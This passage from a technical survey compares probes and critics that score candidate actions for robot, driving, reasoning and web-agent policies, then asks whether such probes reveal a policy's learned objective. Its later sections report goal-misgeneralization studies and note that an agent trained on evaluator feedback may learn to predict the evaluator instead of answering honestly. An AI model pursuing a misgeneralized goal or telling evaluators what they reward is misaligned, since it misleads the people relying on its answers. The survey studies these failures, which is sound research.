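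On a physical robot arm, V-GPS raised the average success rate of a version of Octo from 24% to 44% over six tasks. It helped mainly with timing. For example, Octo often dropped a mushroom before reaching the cloth, and the critic gave higher values to actions that kept the gripper closed until the mushroom was in place. In simulation, the same critic raised the average success rate of each of the five policies tested by 1 to 16 points, although some individual tasks got worse. These policies are now old, and several were weak, which left a lot of room for improvement.

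Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, use a simulator to train the critic but not to run the robot. They first explore a frozen policy's actions with tree search and record the average return of each action tried. A separate model built on a small vision-language network then learns to predict those returns. It has five output heads, and the selector maximises

$$\mu(s,a) - \lambda_1\sigma(s,a) + \lambda_2\log p(a \mid s),$$

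where $\mu$ is the average of the five predictions, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, and $p$ an estimate of how often the policy proposes actions like $a$. Subtracting $\sigma$ penalises actions on which the heads disagree, which are more likely to have inflated scores.

Their comparison on 12 simulated tasks from RoboTwin 2.0 keeps the policy fixed and changes only the selector:

| Selector for Pi0.5 | Average success |
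|---|---|
| None | 62.7% |
| V-GPS | 64.7% |
| TACO | 65.3% |
| Critic distilled from tree search | 67.8% |

TACO is an alternative to a value probe that also reads the policy's own representations, but it estimates how familiar each candidate action is and picks the most familiar one. It did slightly better than V-GPS and came within 2.5 points of the distilled critic. An action can therefore be worth choosing simply because it resembles the training data, and a probe trained on success might partly be detecting that resemblance. Comparing a value probe with a familiarity score on the same candidates would test this.

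Xie and colleagues adapted both the policy and the distilled critic to a physical two-armed robot using 500 real demonstrations. The critic raised success from 107 to 139 of 250 attempts. Choosing an action took 0.34 seconds with 64 candidates and 0.12 seconds with one, so removing the simulator at run time eliminates most of the computing time that made the Pi0.5 experiment impractical.

Their ablation is also relevant to how a probe's training data should be labeled. In a navigation task with a language model as the policy, the success rate was 39.2% with a single candidate, 50.8% when the critic learned from ordinary attempts, and 56.1% with the full method, where the critic learned from tree search. So labels from ordinary attempts, like those Zhang and colleagues use, provided about two thirds of the gain, and search provided the rest. On a household benchmark, a quarter of the search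 data gave a gain of 2.6 points and the full set gave 14.4, which makes it more plausible that the RobotWin student had too few examples.

### Reusing a driving policy's critic

Policies trained by reinforcement learning often come with a critic that developers discard after training. Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) keeps it. The driving policy, DriveRL, learned by actor-critic training in simulated traffic, and outputs a distribution over changes in acceleration and steering. At run time, the selector compares the most likely action with up to 63 sampled alternatives. It simulates five steps after each, with the policy choosing the later actions, and computes

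$$S = \sum_{\ell=0}^{4}\gamma^\ell r_\ell + \gamma^5 V(o_5),$$

where $V$ is the critic and $o_5$ the observation after five steps. If the simulated drive ends early, for instance in a collision, the later terms drop out. The car takes an alternative only if its score beats that of the most likely action by at least 0.03.

This selector avoids several weaknesses of the Pi0.5 one. The rewards and the critic's estimate are in the same units, the critic learned the value of the same policy whose actions it helps choose, and the margin makes small errors less likely to cause a switch. The improvement was still small. On nuPlan, a driving benchmark scored from 0 to 100, the average rose from 93.01 to 93.12 with 8 candidates and to 93.57 with 64.

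One reason may be that training had already shifted the policy towards actions that the critic rated highly, so few sampled actions were much better than the default. The policy's score was also already close to the maximum. An imitation policy such as Pi0.5 has not been trained with a critic, so a selector has more room to improve it.

Most of the gain came in tests where other vehicles replay recorded movements, and the average barely changed in tests where they react to the car. The selector's predictions hold each vehicle's current acceleration and rate of turn constant, so they don't account for reactions to the car. The scaling test varies only the number of candidates, so it does not show how much the critic adds to the five steps of simulated reward.

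### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

These experiments use different policies, tasks and simulators, so their gains can't be used to rank the methods. A fair comparison would have every method choose from the same candidates. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) describes such a comparison for Cosmos Policy. From each saved state, it runs the first 16 actions of each of eight candidates, then lets the same policy finish every attempt, using the same random seeds. Every selector then chooses among these candidates and is scored on the recorded outcomes. The paper also checks the simulator's images, because a graphics bug can corrupt them. A probe that reads camera images after a simulator reset needs the same check.

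For Pi0.5, the selectors to compare would be random choice, the success check with reward but no probe, the same check with a Pi0.5 probe, the same check with a DINOv2 probe, a separately trained critic, and a familiarity score. All of them should replan equally often, and those that need training should learn from the same attempts. In one test in *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), taking the highest-scored of 16 actions did worse than taking a single action when the scorer was trained on 500 pairs of actions, but better when it was trained on 2,000.

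Accuracy on recorded pairs cannot replace this test. In the same paper, a scorer that reads camera images ordered 87% of held-out pairs correctly, and one that reads the simulator's state ordered 88% correctly. But when a planner searched hard for high-scoring actions, the average return was 283 with the image scorer and 504 with the state scorer.

The comparison also needs an estimate of how well the best possible choice would do. A *held-out oracle* provides this by picking the candidate that did best in some trial runs and measuring its success in others. Using the same runs for both would overestimate its success, because the candidate may have done best partly by luck.

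*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* comes closest to this design for probes. It compares a probe on the future state that Cosmos Policy predicts, a probe on the real state 32 steps later, and the value head that Cosmos Policy learned in training. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, relative to the policy's own action chunk.

| Task | Held-out oracle | Probe on predicted future | Probe on real later state | Value head |
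|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on stove | +11.2 | −1.7 | −7.0 | −9.0 |
| Move object from counter to cabinet | +2.7 | −5.5 | −9.8 | −22.6 |
| Move object from counter to sink | +13.1 | −2.0 | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| Turn on microwave | +12.3 | +9.7 | +9.3 | −14.4 |

The probes did at least as well as the value head on every task, but they clearly beat the policy's own chunk only on the microwave task. Each task had only 15 to 36 starting states, so the individual figures are uncertain. Using the real later state didn't reliably help either, so poor prediction of the future can't explain all the errors on the stove and cabinet tasks. In a separate test, the most successful selector kept the policy's own chunk in 58% of decisions and otherwise used a learned ranking. It gained 2.0 points (95% interval −2.8 to +7.6), while the held-out oracle gained 11.2.

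## Results in language models

A selector for a language model can choose between whole answers, single reasoning steps, or a software agent's possible next actions, such as clicking a button. When the candidates are only text, the selector needs no simulator, because the model's activations at the end of a finished candidate already represent the next state, and a probe can score them with almost no extra compute. When the next state depends on a website's response or a person's reply, the selector has to estimate the action's value before it knows that state.

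### Choosing between whole programs

Li and colleagues tested Q-Probe on 500 problems from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. For each problem, the softmax rule with $\beta = 0.1$ picked one of 48 programs that Code-LLaMA-7B had written. They also applied the same probes to HumanEval, whose 164 problems have a slightly different format and were not used in training.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
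|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 29% | 24% |
| Greedy decoding | 38% | 30% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 42% | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on successful programs | 42% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned reward model, highest of 48 | 34% | 26% |
| Probe, squared error | 38% | 29% |
| Probe, policy-gradient loss | 46% | 34% |
| Same probe, with five solved examples | 52% | 39% |
| At least one of 48 programs passes | 76% | 77% |

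On MBPP, the best probe scored 17 points higher than a random sample, about a third of the 47 points that a perfect selector would have gained. For someone who wants working code, greedy decoding is the more practical baseline because it generates one program instead of 48. The best probe beat it by 8 points, and the squared-error probe only matched it.

The reward model's low score is surprising because it also starts from Code-LLaMA-7B, and its training adjusts the model itself to judge programs, so it should be able to learn anything the probe can. It may have overfitted, since it was fine-tuned on only 464 problems. Selection also differed, as the reward model was used to pick the highest-scoring program every time, while the probes were used with softmax. The result therefore doesn't show that frozen activations beat a trained verifier in general.

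The probe trains in a few seconds, and with only 50 training problems the policy-gradient version reached about 40% on MBPP. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 45%, compared with 25% for a random sample and 29% for greedy decoding.

Using a probe to choose actions also worked on human preferences, where answers can't be tested for correctness. Using LLaMA-7B and the pairwise loss, Li and colleagues raised the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer from 37.9% to 50.1%. KTO, a fine-tuning method that changes the model's weights, reached 51.5%, and a probe on the KTO-tuned model reached 55.0%. Probes with two or three layers did worse than the linear one because they overfitted.

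Several later methods score unfinished reasoning instead of complete answers. This lets a search abandon a bad line of reasoning early, but the probe has to predict how good a solution will be before it is written.

### Choosing the next paragraph

Xu and colleagues use their dopamine probe to choose each paragraph of a mathematical solution. The model writes four candidate paragraphs, the probe predicts how much each one changes the chance of a correct answer, and the search continues from the one with the highest prediction. Because all four follow the same text, they start from the same chance of success, so the one with the largest true change also leads to the highest chance of success.

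| Accuracy on MATH500 | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 69.6% | 67.0% | 47.3% | 61.3% |
| Random choice among the four | 77.3% | 74.8% | 46.3% | 66.1% |
| Majority vote over whole answers | 64.8% | 76.0% | 54.2% | 65.0% |
| Highest average log-probability | 72.2% | 78.7% | 41.7% | 64.2% |
| Highest minimum log-probability | 74.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 66.2% |
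| Model's own rating of each candidate | 78.7% | 76.0% | 47.2% | 67.3% |
| Dopamine probe | 79.6% | 82.7% | 54.6% | 72.3% |

As in the robot experiments, random choice is the right comparison because it samples four paragraphs in the same way as the probe method and differs only in not using the scores. Greedy decoding also differs in how the model generates text. On average, the probe method beats greedy decoding by 11.0 points and random choice by 6.2, so almost half of the larger lead comes from sampling.

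Some baseline results are odd. A majority vote usually beats a single sample, but on the smaller Qwen model it scored 12.5 points below random choice. Noise or some detail of the evaluation must have a large effect on these results.

The test may also have been small. Seven of Llama's eight reported accuracies (including a baseline not in the table) and six of the smaller Qwen model's eight match a whole number of correct answers out of 216, the total that three runs on 72 problems would give. If the test worked this way, choosing Llama's answers with the probe gave 118 correct, compared with 117 for the majority vote and 100 for random choice. On the smaller Qwen model, the probe gave 172 correct and random choice gave 167. The gain appears on all three models, so chance is a less likely explanation for the average gain than for the gain on any one model.

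Xu and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of MATH500 and do not say whether the search used only the remaining problems. A probe could do better on problems it trained on by recognising familiar solutions. A subset of 72 would fit within the remaining 20%, so the search may have used only held-out problems.

The paper also does not state which data were used to find "the optimal layer", whose probe it used. Running the search with every layer and reporting the best result would inflate the measured accuracy, whereas comparing the layers' predictions on separate problems would avoid this. Suppose 30 layers are equally good and each measured accuracy has 3 points of random error. The best of them would then look about 6 points better than it is, which is as large as the whole gain over random choice. The choice of layer probably mattered, because on the smaller Qwen model the rank correlation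 between predicted and measured changes averaged only 0.28 across layers, even on decisive paragraphs.

A transfer test avoids the question of whether the probe's training and test data share problems. With a probe trained on MATH500 choosing among candidates, Llama-3.1-8B solved 94.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 90.7% for both random choice and greedy decoding. The best of the other methods, which compares each candidate's log-probability before and after reinforcement learning, scored 92.8%. That method relies on the link between reward and log-probability that holds for optimally trained policies.

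Unlike these experiments, *Internal Value Functions* (2025) includes a comparison with separately trained process reward models. It uses a reasoning model's hidden states to predict how likely a partial solution is to end in the correct answer, and applies the prediction in several search methods. On hard reasoning benchmarks, this approach matched or outperformed the external reward models with much less computation. Some reduction is expected because an external model has to process every partial solution again, while the policy has already computed its own hidden states.

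### Moving computation to better lines of reasoning

*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo et al., 2026) describes Gambit, a system that uses scores to decide which solutions get more computing time. Gambit starts 256 solutions to the same problem. At the end of each reasoning step, a two-layer network scores the last layer's activations, and a solution's rating is the average of its scores so far. Every 200 tokens, Gambit stops the 16 solutions with the lowest ratings and starts 16 new continuations from the highest-rated ones. It branches only from solutions at least 12,000 tokens long, because early scores are unreliable. At the end, Gambit chooses the answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their ratings.

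Gambit's scoring network comes from STEP, an earlier method that stops weak solutions but doesn't replace them. Across three models and five benchmarks, a plain vote among 256 independent solutions was right 73.2% of the time on average, compared with 75.3% for STEP and 76.7% for Gambit. Gambit generated 20% to 69% fewer tokens than the plain vote, mainly because a new continuation reuses the text and stored activations of the solution it branches from. In a timed run, scoring and bookkeeping took less than 1% of the total time.

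The individual gains are less certain than the average gain. AIME, one of the competitions, has 30 problems a year, so Gambit's 3.3-point lead over STEP on AIME 2025 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model amounts to one problem. Gambit and STEP use the same scorer, so comparing them tests only the search rule. Running Gambit with random ratings could test the scorer, but Yang and colleagues do not report such a run.

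In two examples, the ratings were clearly informative. On a hard AIME problem, 64 solutions were paused midway, and the one with the highest rating was continued 64 times. Of these continuations, 87.5% were correct, compared with 6.2% of independent solutions. If the average chance of success at the pause was 6.2%, at most about 7% of the paused solutions could have had a chance of 87.5% or more, so a random pick would rarely have done so well. On another problem, the success rate rose from 1.6% to 39.1%. Both are hard problems chosen as illustrations, and no average over a whole benchmark is given.

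The second problem asks for the expected number of regions when random lines divide a disk, and the answer is 204. One of the highest-rated solutions gave 203 because it left out the undivided disk. Gambit had started another continuation from a late point in that solution, and there the model checked a smaller case, found the mistake and answered 204. The wrong solution was rated 0.610 and the right one 0.632. A slip in the last line hardly changes a rating averaged over a long solution, so the rating seems to have identified a good approach, and the extra continuation corrected the arithmetic.

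Yang and colleagues also trained their own scorer, a small transformer that reads the activations from all steps so far, using only the correctness of the final answer as the label. Within Gambit, it raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 1.7 points but lowered the Qwen model's by 1.6, so access to the full history did not reliably help. They did not compare either scorer with an external reward model.

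### Reasoning in latent vectors

Some models do much of their reasoning in activations and write out only the answer. Huginn-3.5B starts from random noise and runs the same block of layers 32 times before it produces its output. A reward model that scores text has nothing to score until the answer appears.

Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a small classifier on Huginn's 32 successive states to predict whether the answer would be correct. The labels came from five sampled answers per training problem. Their selector draws one of $N$ candidates at random and accepts it with probability

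$$e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the candidate's score and $r_{\max}$ the highest score in the set. If it rejects the candidate, it draws again. An accepted candidate therefore has the same distribution as under Q-Probe's softmax rule.

On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the classifier's AUROC was close to 1.0, but selection raised accuracy only from 51.7% to 53.8%. Huginn's candidates for a given problem are probably usually all correct or all wrong, which leaves selection little to choose between, and the classifier mainly distinguishes problems Huginn can solve from those it can't. Majority voting scored 51.1%, which also suggests that the candidates vary little. Selection helped more on GSM8K, where it raised accuracy from 32.6% to 38.5%, compared with 33.3% for voting.

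Du and colleagues then applied the method to four ordinary language models, treating the activations at successive layers as the sequence of states. With 20 candidates, accuracy averaged 49.1% across five benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for majority voting and 33.1% for the unaided models. The models are old (Llama 2 is one), but the method beat voting in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Because these models write their reasoning as text, an external reward model could have scored the same candidates. The paper does not include this comparison, so it is unclear whether latent activations are a better basis for choosing among candidates than the text.

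*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports its main scoring experiments on COCONUT, a model built on the very small GPT-2. COCONUT reasons in six latent vectors, each computed from the ones before it. This process has no randomness, so every attempt would be identical. The experiments use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, to produce different candidates. The scorer, LatentRM, starts as a copy of COCONUT with an added scoring output, so it is closer to a separate critic than to a probe on a frozen policy.

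Labeling takes a lot of compute. For each training problem, You and colleagues sample eight lines of reasoning with six vectors each, then sample 128 completions from each vector, for a total of 6,144. A vector's label is the share of its completions that are correct. Like Q-Probe's policy-gradient loss, the training loss compares candidates for the same problem, in this case the eight vectors at the same step.

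| Choosing among COCONUT's candidates | GSM8K | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, one attempt | 34.0% | 7.0% |
| Untrained scorer | 28.9% | 5.8% |
| Majority vote | 33.6% | 6.1% |
| LatentRM, labels from final outcomes only | 30.7% | 6.0% |
| LatentRM, cross-entropy loss | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| LatentRM | 35.4% | 7.8% |

The paper gives the number of candidates in this test as both 8 and 32. The trained scorer added about 6.5 points on GSM8K compared with an untrained one, which is close to random choice. But dropout made a typical attempt about 5 points worse, so the net gain over running COCONUT once without dropout was only 1.4 points. LatentRM often missed a correct answer among the candidates. With four candidates, at least one was correct for 46.7% of the problems, while LatentRM's choice was correct for 34.5%. Scoring took only 0.39 of the 1.71 seconds needed for 32 candidates.

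### Choosing an agent's next action

*Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) chooses actions for agents that use websites. At each step, a frozen vision-language model reads a screenshot and proposes three actions, such as clicking a link or typing a date. A separately trained network estimates the value of each, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The network's inputs are a frozen vision-language model's embeddings of the task, the state and the proposed action.

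The training method, *implicit Q-learning*, uses recorded attempts and bootstraps from a state value $V$. The loss for $V$ is

$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.8$, an estimate that is too low costs four times as much as one that is equally far too high. If half the recorded actions in a state have a value of 1 and half have a value of 0, $V$ settles at 0.8 instead of the average, 0.5. The target therefore lies between the value of the data-collecting policy and the value of always taking the best recorded action. For the two Qwen models, whose data contained more failures, Biré and colleagues lowered $\tau$ to 0.7 because the higher setting made the estimates overconfident.

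They tested the agents on 590 WebVoyager tasks, which take place on live websites.

| Policy | One proposed action | Random choice of three | Highest estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

Choosing at random among the model's three proposed actions is a poor baseline for this method. The model lists the actions together, so they are not independent samples, and the second and third are often worse than the one it would have taken by itself. Compared with that action, the gains are 16.9, 7.5 and 6.4 points. These gains required between 9,000 and 17,000 recorded attempts for each policy, far more data than the few hundred problems Q-Probe used.

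Many of the remaining failures seem to occur because the policy doesn't propose the correct action. Biré and colleagues examined a flight-booking task that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent always failed and the GPT-4.1 agent always completed. Taking GPT-4.1's actions as correct, they found that the correct action was missing from the Qwen agent's candidates in 50.3% of steps. This figure covers only one task, and it is probably too high because a different sequence of clicks might also have worked.

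### Whether the activations have to be the policy's own

A probe can improve a policy's answers without access to the policy's own activations. Whether a finished program passes its tests depends only on the program, so any model that understands code well enough could supply the activations. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, whose activations are not public, by running its programs through CodeLlama-70B and fitting the probe to that model's activations. On MBPP, success rose from 65% to 69%. This was about a quarter of the possible gain, compared with about a third when a probe scored Code-LLaMA-7B's programs using that model's own activations. Embeddings from OpenAI's public interface worked less well, so it matters which model encodes the programs.

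Unfinished reasoning is different because its value depends on which model continues it. A paragraph that leaves a long multiplication to do may be a good step for a large model but a bad one for a small model that often makes arithmetic mistakes. The policy's own activations might contain information about how it tends to continue that another model's activations lack. One could test this by running the same partial solutions through a second model of similar size, fitting the same kind of probe to the same labels, and comparing how well the two probes choose actions. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report such a test, so their gains could come from information about the text that another model's activations would also contain.

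Xu and colleagues' value probe predicted whether a model's answer would be correct before the model had written any of it, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave an AUROC of 0.62, and for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, it predicted correctness better than the probe on both benchmarks.

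## What the probe shows about the policy's objective

Testing whether a policy was already aiming at success requires a definition of the policy's aim that does not depend on the probe. It is not enough that a probe on the policy's activations predicts success and that choosing actions by the probe's score brings more success.

A policy's *learned objective* is what its choices tend to bring about, including in situations unlike those it was trained on. It is distinct from the training loss, which is the number the optimiser lowered (for Pi0.5, the distance from demonstrated movements). It is also distinct from the environment's reward, which a designer attaches to events, and from the probe's labels, which a researcher calculates from recorded attempts. All of these can agree during training and diverge later.

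In simple settings, researchers can measure a learned objective just by observing choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Most agents went through a second stage of training with its own goal object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair. They fitted a score for each object so that

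$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big).$$

The scores predicted the more frequent choice 89.7% of the time on pairs left out of the fit, although these agents never had to choose between two objects in training. Preferences from the first stage partly persisted through the second, so two agents with the same final reward can have different learned objectives. The study covers one network design and one kind of maze, with a single random seed per agent.

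Some policies have no learned objective in this sense. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a policy's path through a small grid was better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a rule without one. The probability of being goal-directed was above 0.999 for a policy that still walked to the goal's old position after the goal was moved, but only 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and got stuck when it started elsewhere. A robot policy that mostly replays demonstrated movements might be more like the second policy.

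### Three readings of a decoded value

Suppose that a probe on Pi0.5 outputs 0.7 for a camera image of a half-pushed plate. There are at least three ways to read that number:

- *Expected outcome.* Attempts by the data-collecting policy from states like this one have an average label of 0.7.
- *Pursued quantity.* Pi0.5 has an internal estimate of 0.7 and favours actions that raise it.
- *Scene summary.* Pi0.5's activations describe where the plate and gripper are, and the probe's weights turn that description into a forecast.

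If the probe fits well and the new state resembles the training data, regression makes the probe's output an estimate of the expected outcome. This expected-outcome reading is compatible with the scene-summary reading, because a summary of the scene is one way to produce an accurate forecast. Only the pursued-quantity reading, in which the policy pursues the quantity the probe estimates, is about the learned objective.

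A probe trained on labels from a skilled policy and one trained on labels from a clumsy policy would both be accurate, but they would give different values for the same image. Pi0.5 is the same in both cases, so at most one of the probes could match its objective.

Zhang and colleagues' results with image encoders support the scene-summary reading. DINOv2 does not choose actions, so it cannot pursue an objective, but a probe on its output predicts success on new tasks almost as well as a probe on Pi0.5.

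### From decodable success to an aim at success

The inference that the policy has an aim starts from the match between the probe's predictions and the outcomes of attempts the probe was not trained on. For Pi0.5, this match is well supported on familiar tasks.

It then has to assume that the network itself computed the forecast and that the policy's choices depend on that forecast. An accurate probe does not establish either assumption, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of presence and use.

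A policy can use an estimate of success without trying to raise that estimate. For example, a language model might write "I'm not sure" whenever its estimate of success is low. The wording depends on the estimate, but it does nothing to make the answer right. Raising the estimate is one of the policy's aims only if the policy favours actions because they lead to higher estimates.

The last assumption is that the policy's choices bring about what the researcher labeled "success", in new situations as well as familiar ones. This is the weakest step, because the researcher chose the labels. If we swap the 1s and 0s, a linear probe fits the new labels exactly as well, with the signs of its weights reversed. Success and failure are therefore equally decodable, so decodability alone can't show that the policy aims for success rather than failure.

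A reader commenting on the Pong study by Dumas and colleagues raised the related objection that fitting a probe with the true reward is "cheating" if the purpose is to find out what the network values. The alternative is to look at how a feature affects behaviour, but the same reader noted that it is then hard to separate what the agent wants from what it believes will happen.

### An agent trained with the cheese in one corner

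Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. It could still solve mazes, but its choices no longer earned the reward. They call this *goal misgeneralization*. The idea of such a test goes back to Hubinger in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

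Suppose such an agent stands at a junction 20 steps from the corner, and a researcher trains a value probe on its attempts from there. The researcher labels each attempt as Zhang and colleagues do, with $0.99^{19} \approx 0.83$ if the agent reaches the cheese in 20 steps and 0 if it misses it.

| Position of the cheese | Label for an agent that seeks the corner | Label for an agent that seeks cheese |
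|---|---|---|
| In the corner, 20 steps away | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| On the way to the corner, 5 steps away | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| In a side branch, 5 steps away | 0 | 0.96 |

Only the first row occurs in the training mazes, where the two agents produce the same labels and "reached the corner" gives the same labels as "reached the cheese". More recordings from those mazes therefore cannot show which objective the agent has. They also cannot show what the probe will do in the other rows, because a probe that tracks the distance to the corner fits the data as well as one that tracks the distance to the cheese.

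Suppose the researcher moves the cheese, records new attempts and refits the probe. If the activations contain the position of the cheese, the probe can learn the values in the middle column, which are high when the cheese lies on the agent's route and 0 when it doesn't. This probe could pass the matched-pair control because it correctly orders two mazes at the same time step. It would predict success accurately even though the agent is not seeking cheese.

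*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals can produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in other environments. When the training signal is an evaluator's feedback, the agent may learn to predict the evaluator instead of answering honestly, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training.

Real networks can have more complicated objectives than "go to the corner". In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. Predicting from three distances, including the straight-line distance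 between the cheese and the junction, was right 82.4% of the time. The agent's objective therefore seems to depend on the maze, and the agent is more drawn to cheese that is nearby.

Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer track where the cheese is. They replaced these channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. If the cheese was elsewhere in that maze, the most likely action at the junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. So the network represents the cheese's position and uses it, but the agent still often goes elsewhere. Even if intervening on a decoded quantity changes a policy's actions, this does not show that the policy consistently pursues that quantity.

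A critic's value estimates may not reveal the actor's objective. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 attempts that reached it, although the critic had given its highest value to the position just before the wall. The actor's choices fit the goal of moving right and the critic's estimates fit the goal of being at the wall, but the reward was for collecting the coin. Both networks were extrapolating beyond their training, but a claim about a learned objective has to cover such cases.

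The variety of training situations can determine which objective the policy learns. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins throughout it. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept using location unless the region that contained the cheese in training was quite large.

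The network's own tendencies also affect which feature an agent learns to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young's agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour. The success labels from training would be the same whichever feature the agent had learned.

A probe can be trained on the policy's own choices instead of the researcher's reward. The post *models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes probes trained to predict which tasks the language model Gemma-3-27B prefers. The probes still predicted the model's preferences when a system prompt changed them, and pushing activations along the probe's direction had a weak but statistically significant effect on the model's choices. This approach comes closer to measuring a learned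 objective. But if the choices were recorded only in situations where different objectives lead to the same action, we still wouldn't know which objective the probe measures. The maze agent's choices during training, for example, fit both seeking the cheese and going to the corner.

### Measuring the Bellman residual

Comparing a probe with a true value function helps to test the expected-outcome reading. For a transition from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with reward $r_t$, the *temporal-difference error* of a probe $\hat V$ is

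$$\delta_t = \hat V(s_t) - \big[r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})\big].$$

Its average over everything that could follow $s_t$ is the *Bellman residual*, or Bellman error:

$$\epsilon(s) = \hat V(s) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \hat V(s') \,\big|\, s\big].$$

A Bellman-consistent probe has a Bellman error of zero in every state. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) note in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the Bellman error and the temporal-difference error are identical only when the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

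To measure the residual for the Pi0.5 probe, a researcher would hold out whole attempts, because frames from the same attempt resemble each other. The discount and reward must match the labels, so $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is 1 at the last step of a successful attempt and 0 at every other step, and the value after the end is 0. Because Pi0.5 samples its actions, the researcher would then restore each saved state many times and let the data-collecting policy continue from it. They would average $\delta$ before squaring it, since squaring first would count ordinary randomness as inconsistency.

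If the simulator is unavailable, the researcher can run a weaker test on the recorded transitions. For a consistent probe, $\delta_t f(s_t)$ averages zero for any function $f$ of the state. The researcher can check whether $\delta$ averages zero within groups of states, such as those with high scores or those with a closed gripper. A clearly nonzero average in any one group is enough to reject consistency.

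A small average residual can be misleading. A probe that outputs 0.3 for every image has a residual of only 0.003 on an ordinary step, but a large error at the last step of a success, where it should output 1. Attempts in the LIBERO-Goal dataset average 223 frames, so averaging over all transitions would almost hide that error. A report would be more useful if it gave the residual for final steps separately and included a constant probe for comparison.

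Fujimoto and colleagues explain why the residual is a poor measure of accuracy in general. With $\Delta$ for the probe's error relative to the true value,

$$\epsilon(s) = \Delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s')\big].$$

Errors that neighbouring states share mostly cancel in the residual. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a probe that is 0.3 too high everywhere has a residual of 0.003, while one whose errors are randomly $+0.3$ or $-0.3$ has an average absolute residual of about 0.3. The bounds imply that an average residual of 0.01 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.005 to 1, which is almost the full range of possible errors for a probability of success.

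Missing data can also hide a probe's errors. Suppose the true value is zero everywhere and the dataset has only one transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$. A probe that outputs 0.5 for $s_0$ and $0.5/\gamma$ for $s_1$ has zero residual on that dataset, although both values are wrong. The same can happen wherever the recordings leave out what follows a state.

In standard benchmarks, Fujimoto and colleagues found that networks trained to minimise the Bellman residual directly had the lowest residuals but larger value errors than networks trained with a fixed target for the next state, even when the data came from the target policy. Networks trained on observed returns, as the Pi0.5 probe was, had the highest residuals, but ranking the three kinds of network by residual did not rank them by value error. A large residual would therefore show that the Pi0.5 probe's estimates are inconsistent with one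 another, but not that they are poor forecasts. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) found a similar mismatch between the residual and the quality of a policy in randomly generated problems, where the quickest way to improve the policy could greatly increase the residual.

A sensible test would measure both the residual and the error against actual returns from restored states. Zhang and colleagues report neither for their probe. The language-model probe of Xu and colleagues is more likely to have a low residual, because its training loss penalises disagreement between successive predictions. Their main measure, AUROC, does not test this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

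### The reward implied by a set of values

The Bellman equation also works in reverse. Given the values, the discount and the dynamics, it yields the average reward that the policy earns in each state:

$$r_\pi(s) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V(s')\big].$$

In Murphy's three-state corridor, the best policy always goes down, and its values are 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the implied rewards are $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.90 = 0$, $0.90 - 0.9 \times 1.00 = 0$ and $1.00 - 0 = 1$, which are the true rewards along the policy's path.

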